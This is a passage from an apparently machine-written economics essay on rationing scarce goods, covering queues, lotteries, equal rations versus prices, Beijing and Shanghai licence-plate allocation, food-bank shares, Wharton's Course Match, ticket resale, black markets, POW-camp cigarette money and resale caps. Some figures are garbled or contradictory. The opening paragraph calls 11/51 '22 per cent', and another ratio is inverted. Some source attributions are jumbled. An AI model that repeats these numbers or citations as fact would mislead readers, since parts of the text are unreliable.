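With ten seats and 50 people, the queue yields 11/51, or 22 per cent, as much as the lottery, which matches the 55 hours against 255. The queue does better if most people care little about getting a seat. In one of Koh and colleagues' cases, half the people would be willing to wait less than a quarter as long as the keenest possible person. The queue then beats the lottery if more than half of the applicants can get a seat, but with ten seats for 50 people it yields only 55 per cent as much. If there is no limit to how keen a few people can be, a queue can win even when seats are very scarce. Koh and colleagues also let the burden of waiting vary with how much people want the good, which did not change which rule was better.

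Shared tastes, which make queues more wasteful, therefore strengthen the case for a lottery.

Organisers of a lottery must stop people from entering more than once. If applying under ten names gives someone ten times the chance of winning, others will do the same, and people will put their effort into inventing names instead of standing in line. Software can already fill in any number of forms at almost no cost, so a free lottery would need a reliable identity check.

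A draw held months ahead can also leave seats empty, because winners may have something better to do on the day. In *The tradeoff of the commons*, McAfee and Miller (2011) asked why parks rarely let visitors reserve picnic tables. They compared free reservations with first come, first served, assuming that the trip takes little time or money. If people don't know in advance how much they will want a table on the day, reservations never do better. If they do know, reservations do better unless a very large share of people barely want a table. Such people would make a free reservation but would not risk a wasted trip.

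### Equal rations or prices

Some goods can be divided so that everybody gets a share. The ten houses on the bay, split equally among the 400 households, would give each about nine days a year. Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective*, worked out when equal rations do this better and when a market does.

In Weitzman's model, a household buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

where p is the price, and A and B are constants. ε is how much more or less than average the household wants the good, and λ is how much an extra pound matters to it, which is higher for poor households. Across all households, ε averages zero and λ averages one. Weitzman took as ideal what people would buy if they all had the same income, which is the average amount plus ε.

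Equal rations miss this ideal by ε, because they ignore differences in need. The market misses it by Bp(λ − 1), because rich people buy more than they need and poor people less. Weitzman squared these errors and averaged them over all households, which gives the market's advantage as

δ = V(ε) − B²p²V(λ)

where V is the variance and p is now the market-clearing price. If δ is positive, the market does better.

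Suppose that, at equal incomes, 200 of the 400 households would spend 12 days a year on the bay and the other 200 would spend six. Half of each group is rich and half is poor.

| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Market, very unequal incomes | Market, similar incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen and rich | 12 | 9 | 17 | 13 |
| Keen and poor | 12 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Less keen and rich | 6 | 9 | 11 | 7 |
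| Less keen and poor | 6 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| *Average squared error* | 0 | 9 | 25 | 1 |

*Days a year on the bay.*

When incomes are very unequal, a rich household that cares little about the sea gets 11 days in a market and a poor one that loves it gets seven, so equal rations do better. When incomes are similar, the market does better because differences in what people buy mostly reflect what they want. If everybody wanted nine days, equal rations would be perfect.

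Officials could estimate whether rations or prices would do better without measuring need directly. Under Weitzman's assumptions, rations do better if the variance of purchases across the whole population is more than twice the variance among people with the same income. In the very unequal case above, these variances are 34 and 9, so rations do better.

In a post-scarcity economy, everyone might have the same food, clothes and robots. But if a few families owned most of the machines and land, people could still have very different amounts left to spend on days at the bay, which would favour rationing. Weitzman noted that a higher market-clearing price strengthens the case for rations because income then matters more, so cheap production would also strengthen it if it drove up the price of scarce goods. Equal ownership would favour the market, especially for goods that some people love and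 others hardly use.

Weitzman meant the comparison for goods such as medical care, legal aid and basic housing, which many people think should be allocated by need alone. He admitted that this overrides people's own choices, because a poor household might prefer the money to the goods. His model also leaves out what happens to the money the market raises, which Weitzman said "might just be the most relevant consideration of all".

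### Licence plates in Beijing and Shanghai

Even if robots made cars for free, central Shanghai would have no more road space, and the right to put a car on the road there can already cost as much as the car. In November 2026 the city auctioned 4,229 licence plates to individuals at an average price of 93,779 yuan, according to 每日经济新闻's *11月份沪牌拍卖结果公布* (2026). 快科技's *全国最贵的“铁皮”！上海11月沪牌拍卖均价超9.3万元 一张牌顶一辆新车* (2026) notes that this would buy a well-equipped Chinese family car. The sale raised nearly 400 million yuan. Buyers of battery-electric cars can still get a free plate until the end of 2026.

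Shanghai's license plate auction is partly a race. The lowest successful bid was 93,700 yuan, only 79 yuan below the average, and the last successful bid at that price arrived at 11:29:59, one second before the close. More than 16,000 of the 20,384 bidders did not get a plate.

Beijing has allocated car licence plates by lottery since 2011. *The Welfare Cost of Beijing's Lottery Policy* (Qin, Quan and colleagues, 2023) describes the original rules. Entry was free but limited to people without a car who were registered as Beijing residents or had paid tax there for five years. Winners received a certificate that they had to use within six months and could not sell or give away. In January 2011, about 180,000 people competed for 20,000 plates. By the end of 2019, 3.34 million were competing for about 6,000 a month, and the chance of winning had fallen from 9.4 per cent to under 0.2 per cent.

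Li (2018), in *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, estimated that allocating Beijing's car licence plates by lottery instead of auction cost society 30 billion yuan in 2012. The city issued about 20,000 plates a month at the time, so the loss was roughly 125,000 yuan per plate. An auction would also have raised nearly 20 billion yuan for the city, more than it spent on subsidising public transport.

Beijing residents never had to bid for license plates, so Li (2014), in a working paper, used car sales in Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing and Tianjin to estimate what plates were worth to them. Nanjing and Tianjin did not limit plates in the years studied.

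That working paper also explains how a lottery could produce more welfare than an auction. Suppose one driver would pay 100,000 yuan for a plate but would cause 90,000 yuan of harm through traffic and pollution, while another would pay 50,000 and cause 20,000. Giving the plate to the first driver adds a net 10,000 yuan to society's welfare, and giving it to the second adds 30,000. An auction gives the plate to the first driver, while a lottery gives each an even chance, for an average gain of 20,000 yuan. People who would pay more for a plate tend to drive more and buy cars that use more fuel. In Beijing, however, Li found that this advantage was much smaller than the loss from giving plates to people who valued them less.

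Qin and colleagues asked 937 lottery entrants what they would bid for a plate in an auction like Shanghai's. Those who had not won offered about 10,000 yuan on average, a small fraction of the Shanghai price. Because the lottery was free, even people who hardly wanted a car had little reason not to enter. Qin and colleagues estimate that switching to an auction would bring a gain of about 32 billion yuan, although one passage in their paper gives 20 billion. Their estimate is based on hypothetical bids, but it is close to Li's, which is based on actual purchases.

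Free entry also encouraged people to apply too early, as it does on Stockholm's housing list. *The Dynamic Efficiency in Resource Allocation* estimates that households entered Beijing's lottery at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have bought a car without the limit. Over half the welfare loss in its model comes from these differences in timing. Some winners therefore had to buy a car within six months, years earlier than they would have liked, while other applicants who needed one immediately kept losing.

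### Trade that the rules forbid

Some lottery winners value a licence plate less than some losers do, so both would gain if they could trade. CKGSB's *Restrictions on New Car Purchases*, an economist's column from a Beijing business school, explains that the rules forbid such trades. Øystein Daljord and three colleagues nevertheless estimated in 2021 that people had illegally traded at least 11 per cent of Beijing's plates. They inferred this from the cars people bought. Random winners should have bought much the same mix of cheap and expensive cars as Beijing's buyers did before the lottery, but the mix shifted towards expensive ones.

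The illegal trade moved plates to people who wanted them more, but Daljord and colleagues calculated that the costs of trading illegally used up 61 to 82 per cent of the gains. A buyer whose car is registered in a stranger's name cannot easily go to court if the stranger wants the plate back. Spouses may transfer plates to each other, and Beijing police have detained people who arranged sham marriages for this purpose.

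Beijing now uses three different rules for plates, as 孙's *小客车指标配额公布,北京今年增发8万个新能源小客车指标* (2026) reports.

| Plates in 2026 | Number | Who gets them |
|---|---|---|
| Any type of car, families and individuals | 19,200 | Winners of a lottery |
| Electric cars, families | 119,200 | Families with the most points |
| Electric cars, individuals | 34,800 | Those who applied earliest |

*Plates for companies make up most of the rest of the city's 180,000.*

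Beijing's licence-plate lottery favours families without a car. In the June 2026 draw, 5,365 of 528,855 families won a plate, or about one in 99 (吕 2026, *北京今年首次配置油车指标 超五成被“无车家庭”摇中*). Only 4,235 of 2,546,598 individuals won one, or about one in 601.

Families earn points mainly for the number of relatives and generations applying together and for years of unsuccessful applications. Because these points measure need, families have a reason to look needier than they are, so officials check the kinship and marriages of the highest-ranked families before confirming a licence plate.

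A price cap can turn an auction into a queue, as Beijing's court sales of seized cars show. Each car comes with the right to a plate, and a cap limits the price to 150 per cent of the car's appraised value. In November 2026, 11,504 people paid to bid for 506 cars, according to 北京日报's *超1.1万人竞拍！2026年第二期京牌小客车司法处置结果出炉* (2026). Bidding on 399 of the cars reached the cap in the first round. Ties went to whoever had entered the plate lottery most often, so past failures in the lottery decided who got the car.

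Guangzhou splits its licence plates between a lottery and an auction. Huang and Wen (2019), in *Auction–Lottery Hybrid Mechanisms*, estimate that this hybrid achieves 83 per cent of the efficiency of an auction and 52 per cent of the revenue. Applicants can either bid for a plate or enter the lottery for a free one, so people who urgently need a car have a legal way to get a plate.

### Points for food banks

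An organisation that knows its customers well can ration by quota without finding the market-clearing price. Carlton (1991), in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure*, gives the example of a seller with two customers whose needs are always identical. Giving each half the stock is the best division in good years and bad, even if the seller doesn't know that price.

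Feeding America, a charity that passes donated food to more than 200 food banks, did not know what each one was getting from local donors. Until 2005 it ranked food banks by how much they had received relative to the number of poor people they served, and offered the next truckload to whichever was at the front. A food bank could wait its turn and then get food it already had. Potatoes might go to Idaho, which grows huge quantities of them.

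A group of food-bank directors and University of Chicago academics replaced this system with an artificial currency, points that can be spent only on a limited set of goods. Canice Prendergast, an economist in the group, described the new system in 2017. Each food bank receives "shares" under a formula based on need, and can save them or spend them on truckloads of food in sealed-bid auctions held twice a day. The highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each night, the system redistributes the shares spent that day among the food banks using the same formula.

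The shares that food banks spend each day are returned to them that night in proportion to need. If they spend 100,000 shares in a day, a food bank with 2 per cent of the total need gets 2,000 back. If it spent 5,000 that day, it now has 3,000 fewer than it had that morning, and the other food banks together have 3,000 more. No food bank can run out of shares for long, and none can buy them with money. Small food banks can also buy on credit, and a food bank with too much of something can offer it to the others for shares.

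Shares let food banks show which foods they needed most. They bid far more per pound for cereal and pasta than for fresh vegetables, which many of them could get locally. Bids could be negative, so a food bank could earn shares by taking a load that nobody wanted. In a later study, Prendergast estimated that better matching had raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or $115 million a year. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, and the supply of food rose by more than 100 million pounds.

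Food banks can save shares for later loads, so bidding on one load leaves fewer for others. By contrast, if the concert organiser gave each of the 50 fans 100 points for that one event, they would all bid 100, because leftover points would be worthless. The organiser would then have to break the tie with a lottery.

Giving each person 100 points to spread across five concerts of ten seats each would help if tastes differed, because people could put all their points on the concert they liked best. It would help little if everybody wanted to hear the same cellist. The points also would not show that Anna cares more about music in general than Ben does, because both have the same total.

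### Points for university courses

The University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School uses points to allocate places in business courses. Students used to bid for courses. Some spent all their points on one popular course and got little else, while others finished with points they could not use. Since 2013 Wharton has used Course Match, which is based on a design by the economist Eric Budish. Students report how much they value each course and which ones go well together. The software gives everyone a nearly equal budget and searches for prices that leave almost no course overfull when each student gets the best timetable their budget allows.

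Budgets differ slightly, because with equal budgets the software might find no price that works. Suppose Anna and Ben each have 100 points and both want the last place in a course more than anything else. At a price of 100 both can afford it, and at 101 neither can. If the software randomly picks Anna to get 101 points, only she can afford the place at 101. This is in effect a lottery, but Ben keeps his full budget for other courses.

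Course Match depends on students reporting their preferences accurately. In laboratory sessions with Wharton students, Budish and Judd Kessler found that participants made mistakes in doing so, though the system still gave them better and fairer timetables than the old auction. The same method could work for other scarce goods that people use repeatedly, such as weeks on the bay or evenings at a famous restaurant. It would work less well for goods that people want once in a lifetime or can't value in advance.

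### When cheap places help the poor more than money

Selling the ten concert seats and sharing the money equally among the 50 fans would leave every fan at least as well off as a lottery would, by their own valuation of the seats. If everyone values an hour at £10, the seats sell for £400 each and every fan receives £80. A fan who would have paid £300 gets £80 instead of a one-in-five chance worth £60. A fan who would have paid £500 gets a seat for a net £320 and is £180 better off, while a lottery chance would be worth £100 to them.

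The result holds for any number of seats and fans. With m seats, n fans and a price p, a fan who values a seat at less than p gets pm/n from the sale, which is more than their chance in the lottery is worth. A fan who values a seat at v, where v is above p, gains (v − p)(1 − m/n) from the switch. The calculation assumes people are indifferent to risk.

But the money from a sale rarely goes back to the people who applied. If the organiser split the £4,000 equally among 50 applicants, each would get £80. That payment would attract people who hate music, and with 1,000 applicants each would get £4. A free seat attracts far fewer such people. If the £4,000 goes to a large city's budget instead, most of the 50 fans are worse off with a sale than with a lottery.

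Mohammad Akbarpour, Piotr Dworczak and Scott Kominers analysed this choice in a 2024 paper. They imagine an official who cares more about poor people's gains than rich people's but can only infer who is poor from what people are willing to pay and from public facts such as where they live. Non-price rationing can be better if nearly everyone wants the good about equally, because a low offer then suggests poverty rather than indifference. Applicants must also be poorer, on the whole, than the people who would benefit from the sale revenue. If low offers mostly come from people who don't care about the good, the official should sell it and spend the money on the poor.

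By this test, the case for rationing is stronger for ordinary housing than for original Vermeers. A family that offers little for a home near work probably has little money, but someone who offers little for a Vermeer may just not like paintings.

A government that already paid everyone a regular income could add the proceeds from seat sales to it. Everyone would receive the money, so nobody would gain by pretending to want a seat. People who think a rich fan should have no better chance of hearing a cellist than a poor one would still object, because sharing the proceeds would not change who gets the seats.

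Song compares a market for a scarce good with a system that gives everyone equal points that they cannot transfer. If people can spend the points only on that good, everyone ends up with the same share, which is the best division only if everyone values the good equally. A market can give more to people who value the good more, but it also favours those who start with more wealth. In a simulation with invented figures, equal points produced more total satisfaction unless people with the most to spend tended to own less than their share of the scarce good. That exception would not apply in a post-scarcity economy where the same families owned both the machines and the scarce goods, such as beaches.

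## Resale, favours and the return of money

Equal points can keep wealth from deciding who gets a scarce good, but only as long as people cannot sell their points. When organisers hand out a scarce good without asking how much people want it, some of it goes to people who would rather have something else.

Suppose a lottery gives a concert seat to Ben, who would pay £120 to go, and none to Anna, who would pay £480. If she buys his seat for any price in between, both are better off. Economists call the £360 difference a gain from trade, and they call trade in a good after its first distribution a secondary market. A lottery leaves such gains whenever some losers would pay more than some winners, and equal rations leave them when tastes differ. People will look for a way to trade if nobody stops them.

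### What resale does to a lottery

The 50 fans in the concert example would pay anything from £10 to £500 for one of the ten free seats. On average, a lottery gives only two of the seats to the ten fans who would pay the most.

If winners can sell, the price settles at about £400, at which only ten fans want to buy or keep a seat. About eight winners sell, and the ten keenest fans end up with the seats. The seats are worth £4,550 in total to the people sitting in them, compared with an average of £2,550 without resale.

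Most of this value goes to the people who won the draw. Each winner holds a seat worth £400, whether they sell it or use it, so the winners receive £4,000 between them. The remaining £550 goes to the ten who attend, because they value their seats at more than £400.

A chance to win £400 attracts people who dislike music, just as a share of the money from a sale does. If 1,000 people enter, the 50 fans among them win an average of half a seat between them, so the keenest fans buy almost all the seats from outsiders.

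| What the fan would pay | No resale, 50 entrants | Resale, 50 entrants | Resale, 1,000 entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | £100 | £180 | £104 |
| £450 | £90 | £130 | £54 |
| £300 | £60 | £80 | £4 |
| £100 | £20 | £80 | £4 |

*Average gain to each fan from a lottery for ten seats.*

If only the 50 fans can enter the lottery, resale gives each of them the same average gain as selling the seats and sharing the money equally, but luck decides who gets the £400. If outsiders can enter too, every fan except the keenest would be better off in a lottery limited to fans, with no resale.

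Outsiders can also waste effort. If each entry takes £1 worth of trouble, people keep adding entries until there are about 4,000, and their combined effort is worth about as much as the seats would sell for.

### Concert tickets in 2004

In practice, concert tickets do not go to buyers entirely at random, because the people who most want to go try hardest to buy early. Leslie and Sorensen (2014), in *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, estimated the gains and losses from resale under these conditions.

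*The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2010) matches Ticketmaster's records for 56 large rock concerts in the summer of 2004 with resales on eBay and StubHub. Of about a million tickets, 5 per cent were resold on the two sites, at prices averaging 41 per cent above face value, though about a quarter of these sold for less than face value. Ordinary fans made 46 per cent of the resales and brokers made the rest.

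In Leslie and Sorensen's model, people first decide how much effort to put into arriving early. They then buy a ticket or wait for resale, and finally some ticket holders sell. The researchers inferred how much effort arriving early takes by comparing how fast tickets sold with their later resale prices. When tickets resell for far above face value, people have good reason to hurry and buy on the first day. If sales are slow despite such high resale prices, hurrying must take a lot of effort.

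One study estimated that resale raised the total value of tickets to the people who ended up using them by 5 per cent on average. A third of that gain was offset by the extra effort of getting tickets early and the costs of reselling them.

The gain is small compared with the lottery example, in which resale raises total value by 78 per cent. One reason is that the race to buy had already put many keen fans in good seats. In the 2010 version, resale without costs would raise the net benefit by 11 per cent if fans competed to buy early, and by 58 per cent if they arrived in random order. These estimates were later revised, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that resale matters much more after a lottery than after a race.

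The 2010 version also estimates that costless resale would leave the people who attended the concerts 17 per cent worse off than if there were no resale. More of the best seats would go to the fans who valued them most, but those fans would pay so much more that resellers' gains would exceed the total benefit of the better allocation.

An organiser can take the resellers' profit by charging the market-clearing price from the start. Bhave and Budish (2017), in *Primary-Market Auctions for Event Tickets*, found that, on average, auctioning tickets at the first sale removed the profit from reselling them. Performers then collect the scarcity rent, but fans pay at least as much as they would to a reseller.

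### Free codes for a video app

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in the United States and Canada at the end of September 2025. New users needed an invitation code, which was free. Within days, people were selling codes on eBay.

A reporter paid $12 for a Sora 2 invite code and received it a few minutes later, according to 404 Media's *People Are Farming and Selling Sora 2 Invite Codes on eBay*. The new account came with four more codes, so a seller could use one to open another account, sell the other three and start again. The reporter found about 20 active listings and 30 completed sales. Gulf News' *Why OpenAI’s Sora invite codes are in high demand* cites reported prices of $10 to $45, although OpenAI had banned unauthorised sales.

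Invitation codes are free to issue, but serving each new user costs money because generating video takes a lot of computing. According to Gulf News, invitations helped OpenAI control growth, test its systems and improve content moderation. Computing power and the ability to deal with misuse were scarce. OpenAI could have rationed them by price, but a free app spreads faster, and the shortage of codes may have added to the publicity.

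The codes could not stay scarce for long unless OpenAI limited them. If every new user passed on all four codes, one account would lead to more than a million new ones in the tenth round. Buyers were mostly paying to get in early. Free codes were also available on the chat service Discord but ran out quickly, so some buyers were probably paying to avoid spending time watching for them. There were too few sales on eBay to show how many people would pay for these reasons.

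### Black markets and the length of the queue

In the Soviet Union, the state kept many prices so low that having enough roubles did not guarantee meat or a winter coat. People queued, paid more on the black market, or relied on *blat*, the use of personal contacts to get scarce things. A shop assistant might put aside a coat for a friend who could later get her theatre tickets or an appointment with a good doctor. The friend did not have to repay her at once, and both would probably have called it help rather than trade.

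Black markets let people who hate queuing buy from people who mind it less, but they do not necessarily benefit everybody, because they also change the length of the queue. Gang and Tower (1988) gave a simple proof of this surprising result in *The Stahl-Alexeev paradox*. An earlier model in this line of work, from *The influence of black markets on a queue-rationed centrally planned economy* (1985), shows how waiting times and black-market prices can settle together.

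Suppose there is one free seat. Anna would pay £100 for it, but each hour of waiting costs her £20. Ben would pay £60, and an hour costs him £5. Without resale, Anna gives up after five hours. Ben waits slightly longer, gets the seat and is £35 better off.

If Ben can sell Anna the seat for £80, she will not queue for more than four hours to get it. Ben then needs to wait only a little over four hours, so resale shortens the queue. He ends up £60 better off and Anna £20.

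But then Cal hears about the seat. He does not like music, and an hour of waiting costs him £5 too. Both he and Ben will wait up to 16 hours for a seat that sells for £80, so the queue grows to 16 hours and whoever gets the seat gains nothing. Anna still gains £20, but Ben loses the £35 he would have gained without resale.

Resale therefore shortens the queue if people who value their time highly leave it, and lengthens it if people who value their time less join to make a profit. If everyone values their time equally, resale doesn't change the queue's length. The 50 fans who each value an hour at £10 wait 40 hours for a seat whether or not they can sell it for £400. A post-scarcity economy might be close to this case if nobody earned a wage, but anyone who found waiting unusually easy could still become a professional queuer.

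Poor people may benefit from black markets. In *Rationing, Queues, and Black Markets*, Polterovich (1993) concluded that a group of people on low incomes loses when a country moves from rations and queues to an ordinary market, and loses more if there was a black market before. This is probably because they could sell what they had queued for or received as a ration, and now have to buy it at full price.

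The people who control the goods may gain the most. In Shleifer and Vishny's *Pervasive Shortages Under Socialism* (1991), officials cannot keep their firms' official profits but can keep bribes, so they gain by creating shortages. Platt's *Contests for Priority Access* (2011) analyses secret payments for a place at the front of the line, such as the "key money" that some tenants pay for a rent-controlled flat. A seller who takes such payments can collect nearly everything that buyers would have gained from the low official price, and collects the most when buyers want the good about equally. If most of the 400 households are almost equally keen on the ten beach houses, an official who hands out the houses for free could collect large bribes.

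### Cigarettes in a prisoner-of-war camp

People have also traded where they had no useful official money. *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes the economies of the camps in Italy and Germany where the economist R. A. Radford was held during the Second World War. It deals mostly with officers' camps of 1,200 to 2,500 men. The prisoners produced almost nothing and lived on German rations and Red Cross parcels of food and cigarettes, which they received in roughly equal shares.

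Equal shares did not suit everyone, so non-smokers swapped cigarettes for chocolate. Sikh prisoners at first gave up tinned beef for almost any other food, but soon insisted on jam and margarine. According to one story, a priest set off round the camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes, and came back with a complete food parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. He could do this only if prices differed from hut to hut.

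Within a month the prisoners had stopped pricing beef in sugar and priced everything in cigarettes. Cigarettes were uniform, fairly durable and small enough for minor purchases. Non-smokers accepted them because they could spend them later. Men advertised on notice boards, which brought prices closer together. Laundry cost two cigarettes a garment, and a good pastel portrait cost thirty.

The prisoners also smoked the cigarettes they used as money, so when deliveries stopped, cigarettes ran short and prices fell. One morning in March 1945, after a rumour of new parcels, Radford sold his treacle ration for four cigarettes, which he had earlier failed to sell for three. By ten o'clock the camp knew the rumour was false, and nobody would buy treacle for two. The better brands rarely circulated, because prisoners smoked them and paid with the worse ones.

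The camp's shop and restaurant tried a paper currency, the Bully Mark, which was fully backed by food. People came to use it only there, so it worked much like an artificial currency. After supplies of parcels and cigarettes fell by half in August 1944, people no longer wanted to spend on restaurant snacks, and the shop filled up with unwanted dried fruit. The Bully Mark, at first worth one cigarette, fell to four-fifths of a cigarette and then lower. Holders eventually got its full value, but in cups of coffee or prunes.

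Radford stressed that trade in the camp arose spontaneously rather than as a conscious imitation of the outside world. Economists have often used the camp to illustrate how money began. *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity* (Berg, 2013) disputes that reading. The prisoners had all used money before their capture, so the camp cannot show how people who had never seen money would behave. But people in a post-scarcity economy would also remember money, or could read about it, so the camp is a fair comparison for them in that respect.

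The prison camp is a worse comparison in another way, because the prisoners traded only because they were short of ordinary things such as food and tobacco. Radford wrote that the American troops who arrived on 12 April 1945 brought "an age of plenty", and that economic activity would be redundant if people had infinite means. More jam would indeed have ended the trade in jam. But if everybody in a post-scarcity economy received an equal ration of positional goods, such as nine days a year on the bay and one evening at a famous restaurant, some would want to swap them, as the prisoners swapped chocolate.

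Days on the bay might then serve as money, as cigarettes once did. Many people want them, and it is easy to count them and record who owns each one. However, a day in August is worth more than a day in February, so people would probably spend their February days and keep their August ones. Unlike cigarettes, unused days would also expire.

### Concert seats in a novel

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks imagined such trade in *Look to Windward* (2000). The novel is part of a series about the Culture, a civilisation without money in which intelligent machines do the necessary work and people can have almost any object they want. In it, the composer Ziller is about to give a concert, and there are not enough seats.

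In a passage that the scholar JLW quotes on a blog about economics and science fiction, a character describes what people will do for a ticket. Some invite people they can't stand to dinner, book long cruises with them and agree to go camping. Others trade sexual favours, agree to pregnancies or alter their appearance. Simple swaps have grown into a trade in promises of future favours that "sounds remarkably like money".

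Favours can easily become money. Suppose Ben gives Anna his ticket in return for a promise to go camping with him. If he later wants a portrait and the painter likes camping with Anna, he can pay with her promise. Once people accept such promises because they expect others to accept them, the promises work as money. JLW notes that, in one traditional theory, money arose in the same order, from awkward barter to something easier to pass on.

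Promises of company would make poor money, though. Cigarettes are much alike, but a camping trip with Anna is worth a lot to her friends and very little to most other people, and she may refuse to go with a stranger. Farrell (2003, *The economics of abundance*) draws on the economist Mancur Olson to argue that social goods are hard to divide and measure, so economic reasoning works poorly for them. A small amount of friendship, for instance, is only acquaintance. A commenter on Farrell's essay, recalling the same concert, thought ticket holders would accept little except romantic favours.

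Fiction can show that a set of assumptions has consequences readers had not expected. Banks assumed that objects were free and that people could not be bribed with them, and he still found something for them to trade. The novel is not evidence of how many people would do so, because Banks decided that himself, and he also wanted to be funny. He could have written about a crowd that was content to listen to a recording. Radford's camp is better evidence that trade would appear, and the novel adds a plausible guess about what people would offer when food and cigarettes are free.

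### Ways to stop the trade

Governments and organisers who dislike resale can cap its price, tie the good to one person or rely on disapproval. Britain has chosen a price cap for tickets. On 1 December 2026 the government said it would bring a bill to Parliament within weeks, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026). Under the bill, nobody could resell a ticket to a concert, play or match for more than its original price plus unavoidable fees. Resale websites would have to enforce the cap and limit their own charges, or face fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Houghton (2026) reports in *UK Fast-Tracks Ticket Scalping Ban; Will US Follow?* that the ban could take effect by mid-2027.

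If the government can enforce it, a cap would get rid of people like Cal, who enter only to sell. Someone who falls ill could still get their money back. But someone who holds a £50 ticket and would pay £120 to go will now keep it, even if Anna would have paid £480. Far more people will want the few returned tickets at £50 than can have them, so the websites will need a queue or another lottery. Some buyers may also pay £50 on the website and more in cash.

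Relix's *UK Government to Reportedly Ban Ticket Resale Above Face Value* reports Viagogo's claim that caps drive buyers to unregulated sites and that fraud rates in Ireland and Australia are nearly four times higher than in Britain. Viagogo is a resale company and would lose business under a cap. The difference in fraud rates between countries does not show that caps caused the fraud. The British bill covers social media companies, partly to stop sales from moving to their platforms. Live Nation, which owns Ticketmaster, supports the cap, but it also has an interest because it sells the original tickets.

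New York took a different approach to restaurant tables with its Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect in February 2025. The act forbids websites and apps to list a restaurant's reservations without a written agreement with the restaurant (New York State Assembly, 2024). Weiss (2025) points out in *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations* that the law does not ban selling reservations, and restaurants may still charge for them. It mainly lets the restaurant decide who, if anyone, collects the scarcity rent on a Friday evening table.

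An organiser can go further and print a name on each ticket. Staff then have to spend time checking everybody's identity at the door. A winner who falls ill also leaves an empty seat unless the organiser takes tickets back. Vollmer, an economist at the US Department of Justice, compared refunds with resale from the seller's point of view. With resale, prices adjust when demand changes, so tickets move to people who value them more. Refunds can work better when there is little uncertainty or resale sites charge high fees. The organiser of a free concert could take back unwanted seats and draw new names from the losers. This would fill the seats and give every loser the same chance, but it would not help Anna find Ben.

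When a right cannot be transferred, people have an incentive to trade something else that carries the right with it. Some people in Beijing entered sham marriages to transfer car plates, and tenants in Stockholm disguised sales as flat swaps. To close each route, officials need more information about people's private lives.

Disapproval takes much less effort than inspection, and sometimes it is enough. In the camps Radford described, toilet articles from the Red Cross were scarce and went only to men who needed them. Rules and opinion both forbade trading them, and the ban held. The prisoners strongly believed that each good had a "just price", and they supported the camp's attempt to fix food prices. Notices with prices more than 5 per cent off the official scale could be crossed out. This worked while prices were stable, but when cigarettes ran short, prisoners who wanted to smoke sold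 food below the official price, and the authorities eventually gave up fixing prices. Most prisoners disliked middlemen, yet almost everyone dealt with one at some time.

The two cases suggest that a norm against resale is more likely to last if people see the good as meant for those in need. A man who sold his razor was admitting that he hadn't needed it. The norm is weaker for concert seats, because nobody needs them in the same sense, and many people would not blame a winner for selling.

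The best argument for blocking trade is that it protects equal access. When seats can be sold, they go to the people who can pay most. If a few families owned the machines and the land, they could buy every seat that a lottery had given to somebody else. A lottery with resale gives everyone an equal chance of winning a ticket they can sell, but richer people have a better chance of hearing the cellist.

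But a resale ban leaves winners worse off if they would rather have £400 than the seat, and most of those people may be poor. A ban is easier to justify when outsiders would otherwise crowd out the fans, as in the example with 1,000 entrants, than when the organiser can limit the draw to people who really want to go. Leslie and Sorensen thought restrictions might be warranted if the aim is to protect the people who attend, although lifting the restrictions might do more for total welfare.

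Blocking money does not necessarily make access equal, because it gives people with good contacts the advantage. A Soviet shopper who knew the butcher ate better than one who had only roubles. Favours are also harder to police than sales. If Ben gives Anna his seat and she invites him to spend her August week on the bay, an official would have to decide whether the week was a present or a payment, and even Anna and Ben may not know which it was.
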